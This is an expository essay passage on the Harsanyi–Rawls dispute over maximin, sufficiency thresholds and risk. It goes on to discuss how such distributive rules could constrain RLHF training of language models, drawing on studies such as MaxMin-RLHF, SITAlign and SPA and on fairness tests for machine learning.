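Timmer argues that these objections apply to particular ways of giving priority, which views without a sufficiency threshold can also use. The rules' verdicts mostly support him. The upward objection, in its extreme form, is that a tiny benefit that lifts someone over the threshold beats a far larger one that leaves someone below it. This applies only to the headcount rule and to other views that give absolute priority to lifting people over the threshold. The downward objection applies to every view that gives the badly off lexical priority over others, including maximin and leximin, which extend that priority to people who have enough. The indifference objection applies to threshold views with no distributive principle above the threshold, and to ranking outcomes by total welfare.

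None of the three excludes a threshold that carries limited weight and leaves room for fairness above it. But the demand for a reason to give one welfare level special importance applies to any threshold. Replacing lexical priority with a weight reduces the harm a mistaken threshold can do, but it does not supply that reason.

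## Harsanyi's objection that maximin is too averse to risk

Most of the choices discussed so far had certain outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, giving absolute priority to the worst case can seem unreasonable even if only one person bears the risk. The economist John Harsanyi based his critique of Rawls on this point. He had proposed his own version of the original position in 1953, four years before Rawls published one, and had concluded that people should choose the society with the highest average utility. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that Rawls combined a valuable thought experiment with the wrong decision rule. His argument has four steps:

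1. Principles of justice are those that rational people would choose without knowing their own position in society.
2. Rational people facing uncertainty do not follow maximin. They maximise expected utility, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.
3. For someone with an equal chance of being anyone, the expected utility of living in a society is the average utility of its members.
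4. Rational people in the original position would therefore choose average utility and not the difference principle.

### The two jobs

To support the second step, Harsanyi imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One job is tedious, badly paid and close to home. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago, and taking it means catching a plane that might crash. He gives no figures, so suppose the results have these values:

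| Choice | Plane crashes | Plane does not crash |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | 10 | 10 |
| Chicago job | 0 | 100 |

If the probability of a crash is p, the Chicago job has an expected value of 100(1 − p), which is more than 10 whenever p is below 0.9. This limit is absurdly high only because the table values death only slightly below a dull job. If death is valued at −10,000 instead, the limit falls to about 0.9%, still far above the risk of any ordinary flight.

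Maximin compares only the worst results, 0 and 10, so it favours the New York job at any risk above zero. Making the Chicago job better would not change this. Harsanyi points out that someone who lived by maximin could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

He traces the problem to a failure of continuity in probabilities, rather than in welfare levels. As the risk of a crash shrinks, the Chicago job approaches a certain 100, which is clearly better than 10. Yet maximin favours New York until the risk is exactly zero, when the ranking reverses. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but he thinks it does so only when the option it selects has close to the highest expected utility available.

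Rawls did not defend maximin as a general rule for choice under uncertainty. In *A Theory of Justice*, he gives a counterexample in which one option yields either 0 or n and the other yields either 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000, the first option yields 0 or 1,000 and the second yields 0.001 or 1. Maximin selects the second option however large n becomes, and Rawls agrees that this is irrational beyond some point. The dispute is therefore about whether the original position is different, as his three conditions for using maximin imply.

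### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi distinguishes personal preferences from moral ones. A wealthy capitalist who favours capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, he has to choose between the two systems as if he were equally likely to end up in anyone's position under whichever one he chose.

With n people at welfare levels u₁ to uₙ, each place has a probability of 1/n, so the expected utility is the average welfare level, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n. In the five-option example, U gives an equal chance of 2, 9 or 40, so its expected utility is 17, compared with 6.67 for L. Someone who follows maximin chooses as if they were certain to be the worst-off person.

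One justification for the equal chances is the principle of indifference, under which possibilities should count as equally likely when no evidence separates them. Harsanyi adds, in a footnote, that equal chances can also express the moral principle of giving the same weight to everyone's interests. On that reading, the probabilities are a way of being impartial, and it matters much less whether they describe a real gamble.

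The argument also requires a measure of utility. Harsanyi uses the one that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed, which economists estimate from people's choices between risky options. Rawls objects that such choices reveal attitudes to gambling, which have no moral importance. Harsanyi replies that the choices reveal how much people care about different results. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, Harsanyi infers that winning the $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to that person as losing the $5. This inference seems too quick, because some people buy lottery tickets for the excitement.

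Rawls also questions whose values the chooser should use. In an ordinary gamble, one person assesses every result by their own aims. In Harsanyi's version, the chooser might become a monk or a racing driver and must value each life by the aims of the person living it. Rawls doubts that adding up values from such different standpoints gives a meaningful expectation. Harsanyi thinks moral judgment requires taking up other people's standpoints. In his example, to decide whether a diet rich in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, we have to ask whether they like fish, not whether we do. He is right that their tastes are the ones that matter, but the example supports impartial concern for other people more than it supports treating that concern as a bet on one's own future.

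### Patients and students

Harsanyi also tests maximin as a moral principle with a case in which two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully if treated. The other has terminal cancer and would live for a few more months if treated. He thinks the difference principle requires treating the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, but that common sense supports treating the patient who would gain more.

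Harsanyi's conclusion follows only if the cancer patient has also had a worse life so far. Maximin depends on how people end up, and whoever misses the drug will die now. Suppose that either patient's life would be worth 40 if it ended now, and that the drug would raise this to 80 for the healthy patient or 41 for the cancer patient. The lowest level is then 40 whoever gets the drug, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of the healthy patient. If the cancer patient's life would instead be worth 30 without the drug and 31 with it, maximin favours the cancer patient.

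His next case avoids this difficulty. A society has indivisible resources left after meeting everyone's material needs. It can use them to teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or to give someone with a severe intellectual disability training that would bring a trivial improvement. Maximin requires the training. In another version, a very expensive treatment would help the disabled person slightly, and maximin requires it no matter how many other people lose their higher education. Like the riskless cases, these conflicts involve large losses for small gains, but Harsanyi uses them to show what rational choosers behind a veil would want to avoid.

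Rawls defended giving priority to the worst off by appealing to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi answered that denying people a resource they have no prior right to is not using them as a means. If it were, denying the mathematician an education for the sake of a trivial benefit would be at least as bad.

Arrow (1973) had already made a similar complaint in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*. He argued that there could easily be medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and are expensive enough to reduce everyone else to poverty, and that maximin would apparently require them.

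Rawls thought such conflicts would not arise in practice, because in a society with fair institutions the prospects of the better off and the worst off tend to rise together. Arrow pointed out that a government can easily cut both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes, which helps the rich and hurts the poor. And if everyone's prospects did rise together, maximin and maximizing the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies, so Rawls would lose the contrast he wanted between them. Arrow suspected that the two rules seldom differ much in practice, but thought that maximin would be unacceptable in a world where they did. Harsanyi agreed that it would be unacceptable in such a world, and thought that the rules do differ in important cases in the actual world.

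### How much caution maximin requires

Arrow also showed that maximin is an extreme version of average utilitarianism. The Atkinson formula, the sum of u^(1−γ)/(1−γ), ranks distributions more and more as maximin does as γ grows without limit. Here γ measures aversion to risk in welfare when the formula is applied behind a veil of ignorance, and aversion to inequality when it ranks distributions directly.

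For each of the five options, the table shows the guaranteed level that would be as good as an equal chance of being any of the three people.

| γ | U: 2, 9, 40 | H: 3, 10, 11 | S: 5, 9, 12 | M: 6, 6, 13 | L: 6, 7, 7 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.00 | 8.00 | 8.67 | 8.33 | 6.67 | U |
| 1 | 8.96 | 6.91 | 8.14 | 7.76 | 6.65 | U |
| 2 | 4.72 | 5.72 | 7.61 | 7.31 | 6.63 | S |
| 3 | 3.38 | 4.82 | 7.11 | 6.99 | 6.61 | S |
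| 4 | 2.87 | 4.26 | 6.71 | 6.76 | 6.59 | M |
| 6 | 2.49 | 3.73 | 6.15 | 6.49 | 6.56 | L |

At γ = 2, for example, the value of S is 3 divided by (1/5 + 1/9 + 1/12), or about 7.61. As γ rises, each value falls towards the lowest level in its option. The value of U drops most, from 17 towards 2, because so much of its total belongs to one person. When γ is infinite, only the lowest level counts, which is maximin.

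The flight to Chicago illustrates this extreme. The formula gives no finite score to a level of 0 when γ is 1 or more, so we can assign death a level of 1. The Chicago job is then better if the risk of a crash is below 1/(1 + 10^(γ−1)).

| γ | Highest acceptable risk of a crash |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 91% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 11 |
| 3 | 1 in 101 |
| 6 | 1 in 100,001 |
| Maximin | None |

Even a very cautious person with γ = 6 accepts some risk. No finite γ gives the same answer as maximin at every level of risk, which is the failure of continuity Harsanyi identified.

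Rawls acknowledged part of this, writing that any normal person in the original position would be highly averse to risk, and that average utility might then be so close to the difference principle in practice that one would choose between them on grounds of simplicity. But Arrow and Harsanyi would not apply a large γ to von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because these already reflect each person's aversion to risk and applying γ would count it twice. It makes sense to apply γ to welfare levels like Parfit's, which do not depend on attitudes to risk.

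### Whether the choosers can use probabilities

The veil of ignorance hides how likely a person is to be rich or poor. Rawls argues that nothing known about society supports assuming equal chances, and that people should not stake their descendants' lives on that assumption when they have a safer option. He says the assumption would have a factual basis if a society made many small decisions whose gains and losses fell on people at random. Everyone could then expect to do well in the long run from policies that maximise utility. Real decisions do not work this way, since removing old tariffs on imported food, for instance, may permanently weaken landowners and strengthen the industrial classes.

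Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid probabilities, because every choice implies some estimate of them. Suppose someone must choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and a bet that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Choosing the first implies that they put the candidate's chance of winning at one half or more, and choosing the second implies that they put it at one half or less. In the same way, he says, following maximin amounts to treating the worst possibility as almost certain.

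This description fits the original position, where maximin means judging every society as if one were sure to be at the bottom, but it does not fit every choice. Suppose one bet pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays 10 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 4 either way. Maximin selects the third. But whatever the probability of heads, at least one of the other bets has an expected payoff of 5 or more, so no estimate of that probability supports choosing the third. Harsanyi would take this as further evidence that maximin is irrational.

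Many people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (Peres 2021) discusses a well-known example with two urns of 100 balls. The first holds 51 red and 49 white balls, and the second holds red and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn both when red wins and when white wins. Preferring it when red wins implies that the second urn has fewer than 51 red balls, but preferring it when white wins implies that the second urn has more than 51. People often keep these preferences after noticing the inconsistency. This shows that caution about unknown odds is common, but not that it is rational.

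Even if the choosers reject probabilities, they could adopt rules other than maximin, and Peres describes two. Hurwicz's criterion gives a weight of h to an option's best result and 1 − h to its worst, so it favours the Chicago job whenever h is above 0.1. Savage's minimax regret compares each result with the best that was possible in the same circumstances. Someone who stays in New York could miss out on 90, while someone who takes the Chicago job could lose only 10 compared with staying, so this rule also selects Chicago. A defect of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones. In Savage's example, a committee about to order chicken switches to duck when it learns that goose is also available.

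Peres defends maximin on the practical grounds that it is simple enough for people with little information to agree on, and that social norms often demand prudence from those who decide for others. These are good reasons for trustees to be careful, but they do not explain why a trustee should turn down a huge benefit to avoid a one-in-a-million risk.

Rawls's appeal to descendants is also weaker than it first appears. Harsanyi points out that everyone except the worst off could complain if their ancestors had agreed to maximin, especially someone who had to go without a life-saving drug as a result.

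### Institutions and individual cases

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls replied to the medical and educational examples. In a passage that Harsanyi quotes, he said that maximin does not apply to how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students, because it is "a macro not a micro principle".

Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". A government also has to decide whether scarce medical staff should first treat the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, and its decision may affect hundreds of thousands of people. Anyone who thinks that large and small cases require different principles must say how many people make a case large and why that number matters morally.

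This is unfair to Rawls in one respect. He distinguished the rules of a society from decisions made within them, however many people those decisions affect. A doctor can reasonably follow a different principle from the one that governs taxes and property. But the priorities of a national health service are part of a society's institutions, so the distinction does not exclude Harsanyi's large-scale example. Rawls could exclude it only by treating health care separately, as he did.

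Harsanyi conceded that maximin could be a useful approximation in taxation, where Rawls mainly meant the difference principle to apply, because it requires less detailed comparisons of how much different people gain. Suppose a study based on maximin recommends a top marginal tax rate of 50%, since higher rates would discourage too much work. A utilitarian could conclude that the best rate is no higher than 50%, and probably only a little lower. Harsanyi therefore had little objection to how maximin would work in tax policy, but he objected to treating it as a basic moral principle, because he thought such a principle must be exactly right.

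### Caution and fairness

Rawls also denied that his argument depends on unusual caution. The people behind the veil don't know their own attitudes to risk, and he thought his two principles would be rational for anyone whose aversion to uncertainty is within the normal range. He distinguished maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

This separation answers more of Harsanyi's objection than he allowed. Someone can hold that a society is only as good as its lowest welfare level and still accept small risks, by choosing the policy with the highest expected value of that lowest level. Suppose a safe policy puts everyone at 10, while a risky one puts everyone at 100 but has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving one person at 0. The expected lowest level is 10 under the safe policy and 99.9999 under the risky one, so this version of maximin ranks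 the risky policy higher. It still ranks the trivial training above the mathematics course, because that case involves no uncertainty. The jobs example and the mathematics course are therefore objections to different principles.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed mainly about moral ideals rather than decision theory. Each built a version of the original position to represent his own ideal, so neither wins. This convincingly explains why the technical arguments never settled the matter. Harsanyi's assumption that each person has an equal chance of being anyone already gives everyone's gains and losses the same weight, while Rawls's veil already excludes the information needed to weigh them that way. But a moral ideal can still have unacceptable consequences, and examples remain a fair way to test it.

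Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, locates the disagreement mainly in decision theory, at the continuity axiom. He thinks the most natural reply for a follower of Rawls is to reject the axiom and hold that some losses are so bad that no ordinary gain justifies even a tiny risk of them. Daskal argues that this reply might support part of Rawls's principle of equal liberty but does not successfully defend the difference principle. He also doubts most claims of this kind. If taking a painkiller for a headache carries some risk of disrupting a lifelong project, that is a reason to hesitate, but it makes sense to take it once the risk is small enough.

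Rejecting continuity in this way leads towards a sufficiency threshold. If being above some line matters more than anything else, a chooser behind the veil would maximise the chance of being above it. If that chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, this is the same as maximising the proportion of people above the line, which is the headcount rule. With a line at 10, the chooser would choose H from the five options, because it gives a two-thirds chance of having enough.

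### Thresholds and small risks

A threshold sometimes produces less caution than maximin. In the example of the two jobs, a shortfall rule with a line at 5 rejects Chicago however small the risk of a crash, because the New York job is enough. With a line at 20, the New York job guarantees a shortfall of 10 and the Chicago job has an expected shortfall of 20p, where p is the probability of a crash, so the rule favours Chicago if p is below one half. Under this rule, a gamble that could leave someone below the line can be reasonable only if the safe option would also leave them below it.

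Adler and colleagues extend threshold views to policies that affect many people. In their main version, society adds up everyone's shortfalls below the threshold in each possible outcome and weights each total by the outcome's probability. Welfare above the threshold counts only if two policies tie on this measure. Because the rule applies to the outcomes people may end up with, any chance that one person will fall below the threshold outweighs all gains above it if another policy avoids that risk.

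Suppose 1,000 people each have a threshold of 10. Policy A gives everyone 11 for certain. Policy B gives everyone 100, except that one person has a one-in-a-million chance of getting 9 instead. That person's ex ante expected level under B is 99.999909, far above the threshold. If we the judge the policies by their ex post shortfalls, however, B has an expected shortfall of one millionth and A has none.

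| Rule | Selected ex ante | Selected ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | B | B |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | B | B |
| Headcount | Tie | A |
| Shortfall, ties broken by total | B | A |
| Average with a floor of 10 in every outcome | B | A |
| Maximin, worst possible result | B | A |
| Maximin, expected lowest level | B | B |

The shortfall rule would still select A ex post if B gave everyone else a million units, or if a billion people would gain from B. Harsanyi's objection therefore also applies to this rule, with the threshold in place of the minimum.

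The threshold view does better than worst-case maximin when every policy carries some risk. Suppose the threshold is 10, and one policy carries a one-in-a-million chance that someone falls to 0, while another carries a one-in-ten chance that the same person falls to 5. The expected shortfalls are 0.00001 and 0.5, so the shortfall rule sensibly favours the first policy. Worst-case maximin favours the second, because its worst result is 5 rather than 0. But real policies almost always change somebody's risk of falling below the threshold, so exact ties in expected shortfall are rare and welfare above the threshold would hardly ever affect a decision.

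Judging ex ante avoids this, but it can miss a shortfall that is certain to occur. Suppose a lottery among a million people leaves 999,999 of them at 100 and the loser at 9. Each person's expected level is 99.999909, so there is no shortfall on an ex ante threshold view, although someone is certain to fall below the threshold. Anyone who thinks the threshold protects people's actual outcomes, and not only their prospects, has a reason to judge ex post.

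### Why lexical priority conflicts with expected utility

The difficulty with small risks is part of a more general conflict between lexical priority for people below the line and the social expected utility hypothesis. The hypothesis says that society can give each outcome a number and rank policies by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. If the outcome with everyone at 100 gets a higher number than the outcome with everyone at 11, then a small enough chance of any worse outcome cannot outweigh that advantage. Lexical priority implies that a chance of someone falling below the line outweighs it, however small the chance is.

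Adler and colleagues prove that no ordering can satisfy this hypothesis together with ex post absolute priority and strong Pareto for certain outcomes. Their proof does not even use risk. With the line at 10, compare three outcomes:

- (9.5, 11, 11)
- (9.5, 12, 12)
- (9.6, 11, 11)

The second outcome is better than the first by strong Pareto, and the third is better than both by absolute priority. The numbers for the first two outcomes must therefore have a gap between them, and the whole gap must lie below the number for the third. The same applies to every level just below 10, and each level needs its own gap that doesn't overlap any other. Every gap on the number line contains a fraction, but there are more levels than fractions, so the numbers that the hypothesis requires cannot exist.

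One response is to apply expected utility separately below and above the sufficiency threshold. Society compares policies by their expected results below the threshold, and uses expected results above it only to break ties. The main version works this way. It keeps strong Pareto when outcomes are certain, and it keeps the verdict in favour of A.

Adler and colleagues also consider upper-limit sufficientarianism, the continuous shortfall rule described earlier that ignores all welfare above the line. They show that it too satisfies the social expected utility hypothesis, although it violates strong Pareto.

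Yet this version also selects A, since an expected shortfall of one millionth of a unit is worse than none and the extra 89 units for each person have no value under the rule. Harsanyi's diagnosis was therefore incomplete, because a rule that satisfies continuity can still reject an enormous benefit over a negligible risk if it assigns the benefit no value.

The ex post view is hardest to accept when everyone is sure to end up equally well off. Suppose one policy keeps everyone at a welfare level of 10, and another gives everyone 100, except for a one-in-a-million chance that everyone ends up at 9. Each person's expected welfare is far higher under the second policy, and nobody can end up worse off than anyone else. Ex post absolute priority still requires the first policy. Adler and colleagues prove that this priority always conflicts with the principle that society should choose the policy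 with the higher expected welfare for each person when everyone faces the same risk.

Ex post prioritarianism violates that principle too. With γ = 2, it ranks everyone at 10 above an even chance of everyone at 5 or everyone at 20, although the gamble has an expected level of 12.5. But it ranks the gamble higher once the chance of 5 falls below one third, while the shortfall rule with a line at 10 ranks the gamble lower whenever the chance of 5 is above zero.

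## The rules as limits on what an AI system optimises

Before an AI system can follow maximin or a sufficiency threshold, its developers need a number for how well it serves each user. For language models, that number usually comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Developers train a general language model on examples of good answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score.
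3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for the second step. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)). Equal rewards imply a probability of 50%, and a lead of about 2.2 implies 90%. The paper adds that a learned reward never captures everything people want. For example, a model may learn to write long answers because they score well, even if they are no more helpful.

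A single reward model also averages over people who disagree. Suppose that 80% of raters choose one answer over another 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose it only 10% of the time. The first answer then wins 74% of all comparisons, which gives it a lead of about 1.05 in reward. Separate reward models would give it a lead of 2.2 for the majority and a deficit of 2.2 for the minority. The minority's choices shrink the lead, but training still pushes the AI system towards the majority's answer.

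### Where a rule can enter

Let F(u, π) be the expected reward of person u when the language model is π. A rule for protecting the worst off can enter training in three ways:

- **A threshold as a condition.** Developers maximise the average of F(u, π) among models for which F(u, π) is at least t for every u.
- **Maximin as the objective.** They maximise the smallest F(u, π).
- **Leximin as a sequence of objectives.** They maximise the smallest value, hold it fixed, maximise the next smallest, and continue upwards.

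To see what each limit excludes, suppose that training a system on each of five candidate objectives would produce one of the five options from the earlier example. The third person, perhaps a large customer, has all the bargaining power and can choose any objective the limit allows.

| Limit | Allowed | Third person's choice | Welfare levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All five | U | 2, 9, 40 |
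| Nobody below 3 | H, S, M, L | M | 6, 6, 13 |
| Nobody below 6 | M, L | M | 6, 6, 13 |
| Nobody below 10 | None | None | None |
| Most people at 10 or above | H | H | 3, 10, 11 |
| Smallest total shortfall from 10 | S | S | 5, 9, 12 |
| Maximin | M, L | M | 6, 6, 13 |
| Leximin | L | L | 6, 7, 7 |

A floor of 3 does as much for the first person here as maximin does, but only because the third person happens to do best in M once U is unavailable. Without M, the same floor would lead to S, and without either M or S it would lead to H, where the first person has exactly 3. A floor guarantees only its own level and leaves the rest to whoever has the power to choose. Maximin still lets the third person break the tie between M and L. Leximin removes that choice too by selecting L, which leaves the third person with 6 less and the second person with 1 more.

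### Training a model on the worst-off group

The best-known attempt to use maximin as a training objective is *MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024). They prove a lower bound on how far a model trained on a single reward falls short of the best model for a particular group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters falls. They call this an impossibility result, but any single model will fall short for some group if the groups want different things. The theorem is a reason to worry about averaging, but it doesn't show that maximin closes the gap.

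Their method learns several reward models without data on which group each rater belongs to. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Training then alternates between finding the group with the lowest expected reward under the current language model and adjusting the language model to raise that group's reward. The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model still applies.

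In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews that were too long, while the model trained with maximin wrote reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case for maximin because neither group cared much about what the other wanted.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. When two groups had equal numbers of raters, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy fell to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance. Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures below cover three pairs of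 groups and give the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won by the standards of group A or group B.

| Training | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, A outnumbers B 10 to 1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

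Group B does 10 to 15 points better under maximin than under the single reward with unequal groups. However, the maximin method learned its reward models from evenly split raters, so the row with equal groups is the fairer comparison. Balancing the groups accounts for 46%, 80% and 72% of B's gain in the three pairs, leaving differences of 8, 2 and 3 points. With only 50 prompts, all of these could be chance.

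Group A lost nothing in these comparisons, so they show that maximin can help a minority without making others worse off. They don't show what happens when that help requires a large loss for others. They also involved no human raters, and a win rate judged by GPT-4 is a very indirect measure of anyone's welfare.

Later work has concentrated on how much computation maximin training takes. *MPO* (2025), which proposes combining preferences after training, points out that maximin training requires several reward models and repeated updates, and that competing objectives make it unstable. One likely cause is that the target changes whenever a different group becomes the worst off. *MPO* also describes the objective as protecting the worst-performing "reward dimension". That could be a group of people or a quality such as harmlessness, which changes who or what the rule protects.

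### Thresholds for criteria

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses thresholds of this second kind. It borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people pursue their main goal and accept anything good enough on the others. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set levels. This has the same structure as average with a floor, but the thresholds apply to criteria rather than people. The system's answers can therefore be harmless enough and helpful on average while one group of users gets almost nothing from them.

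SITAlign works as the model writes, without retraining it. For each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be. It then multiplies the model's original probability for that token by e^((Q₁ + λQ₂)/β), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the two estimates and β controls how far the model may move from its usual behaviour. The weight λ is zero when the harmlessness condition already holds by a margin, and it rises when the condition would otherwise fail. Finding the exact λ at every step would take too long, so SITAlign approximates it.

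To choose a threshold, the researchers sorted answers by their harmlessness scores, which ran from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which answers were harmless. GPT-4 judged about 90% of those scoring above −12 to be harmless. With the threshold at −12, SITAlign beat a method that maximises a weighted sum of rewards by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as the original model's. The weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness. Raising the threshold reduced helpfulness and increased harmlessness slightly, though harmlessness eventually levelled off.

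The condition applies to an expected score, so it is an ex ante threshold. If half of the likely answers score −4 and half score −20, the average is −12, so the condition holds even though half of the answers are far below the threshold. To protect people from bad outcomes, and not only from bad prospects, a developer would need a stricter condition.

In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) put one criterion lexically before another. In questions about self-harm, medicine or law, their model must be harmless or honest enough before helpfulness counts. They point out that classical lexical optimisation is infeasible for language models, because it requires finding a large neural network's exact optimum on the first criterion before moving to the second. They approximate it by having the model score pairs of its own answers on both criteria. The training data favour the answer with the higher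 score on the first criterion, or on the second if the first scores are equal.

The results seem to follow lexical priority less closely than the method's description suggests. On one safety dataset, WildGuard, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B gave average scores of 9.79 for harmlessness and 3.20 for helpfulness, while SPA gave 8.85 and 6.22. SPA balances the two better, but strict priority for harmlessness would favour ordinary fine-tuning unless 8.85 already counts as harmless enough.

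The training formula may contribute to this. It weights each pair by the difference between the two answers' total scores. If one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, and the other scores 8 and 4, both totals are 12 and the pair gets no weight, even though lexical priority should settle this kind of conflict. The zero weight follows from the formula, but its effect on the WildGuard scores is a guess.

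Leximin across people would be harder still, since it needs an exact optimum at every stage. The later stages would also rarely matter, because noisy estimates of the lowest level will hardly ever tie exactly in the way that M and L do. Developers could treat differences smaller than, for example, 0.05 as ties, but they would have to justify that margin.

### Fairness tests for groups

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) uses maximin and sufficiency to test finished systems instead of training them. Its tests apply to systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The tests assign a utility to each possible result, such as a loan to someone who cannot repay it, and average it over each social group. If some people have a stronger claim than others, the tests compare only people with equal claims. A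 system passes the maximin test if no other available decision rule would give the worst-off group a higher average. It passes the sufficiency test if every group's average reaches a minimum.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, three of the paper's four authors, later criticised this way of applying the rules. Their *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes one group in which 95% of people are just above the threshold and 5% are far below it, and a second in which 95% are just below and 5% are far above. The following figures fit this description, with 100 people in each group and the threshold at 10.

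| Group | Most people | The rest | Average | Share with enough | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 at 10.5 | 5 at 0 | 9.975 | 95% | 50 |
| 2 | 95 at 9.5 | 5 at 20 | 10.025 | 5% | 47.5 |

The first group fails a test on its average and the second passes. Hertweck and colleagues think this is backwards, and they propose comparing the share of each group that reaches the threshold. That makes sense in their example of a medicine, where half a pill cures nobody. It makes sense less clearly when welfare varies by degree, because the second group has the smaller total shortfall. Squaring the gaps gives totals of 500 for the first group and about 24 for the second. The proposed test applies the headcount rule, so it can have the same defects.

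Maximin on group averages has a similar problem. The worst-off people may belong to a group that is doing well on average, and maximin then directs help to a different group. Chakraborty and colleagues' method has the same problem, since it raises the expected reward of a whole cluster of raters. They did not test for this problem, but it follows from the method's objective.

Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of individuals, which avoids relying on a single outlier, and checking whether some groups are more likely than others to be among them. Leximin includes no such check. If six people earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour, leximin ranks the outcome the same whether or not the three lowest wages all go to members of one marginalised group.

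A test based on welfare can also conflict with the common requirement that a system select the same share of each group. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) applies the Atkinson formula, called alpha fairness in computer science, to decisions such as hiring and lending. In one scenario, selection would harm a third of a disadvantaged group, as when people lose their homes after failing to repay a mortgage. As priority for the worse off increases, the best selection rate for that group approaches two thirds, so the formula never requires lending to people whom a loan would harm.

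### Asking people and asking models

These methods leave open who should choose the rule. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran five studies with 2,508 participants. People who did not know their own position were more likely than those who did to choose a principle that prioritised the worst off, and to endorse their choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk.

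This result supports Rawls's claim that priority for the worst off need not come from unusual caution. It is also compatible with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's finding that groups prefer a floor, since some participants may have favoured the worst off only because a floor was not an option.

Developers might instead hope that a language model has absorbed a sensible idea of fairness from its training data. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared four models from 2024 with human participants on ten problems about dividing goods. One problem is to divide three goods and 5 units of money among three people who each value the goods differently.

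| Person | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets the first good, the second person gets the second good and the money, and the third person gets the third good, everyone ends up with 45. This equal division also satisfies maximin. About 55% of the human participants proposed it, while it appeared in 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's or Llama 3's. Giving the third person both the first and third goods raises the total from 135 to 140, the largest possible, but leaves the first person with nothing except perhaps some money.

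Across the ten problems, the models produced efficient divisions, or divisions in which nobody preferred another person's share, more often than maximin divisions. They rarely chose a maximin division unless it also had one of these properties. Telling a model to care about the worst-off person helped GPT-4o and Claude, but each still satisfied maximin in fewer than half of its answers.

When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of possible divisions, the results changed sharply. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude chose it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never chose it. GPT-4o and Claude could apparently recognise a division that people consider fair but could not reliably construct one. The exact percentages probably don't apply to current models, but the comparison is a reason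 not to infer a system's distributive principle from one type of question.

### Errors near the line and at the bottom

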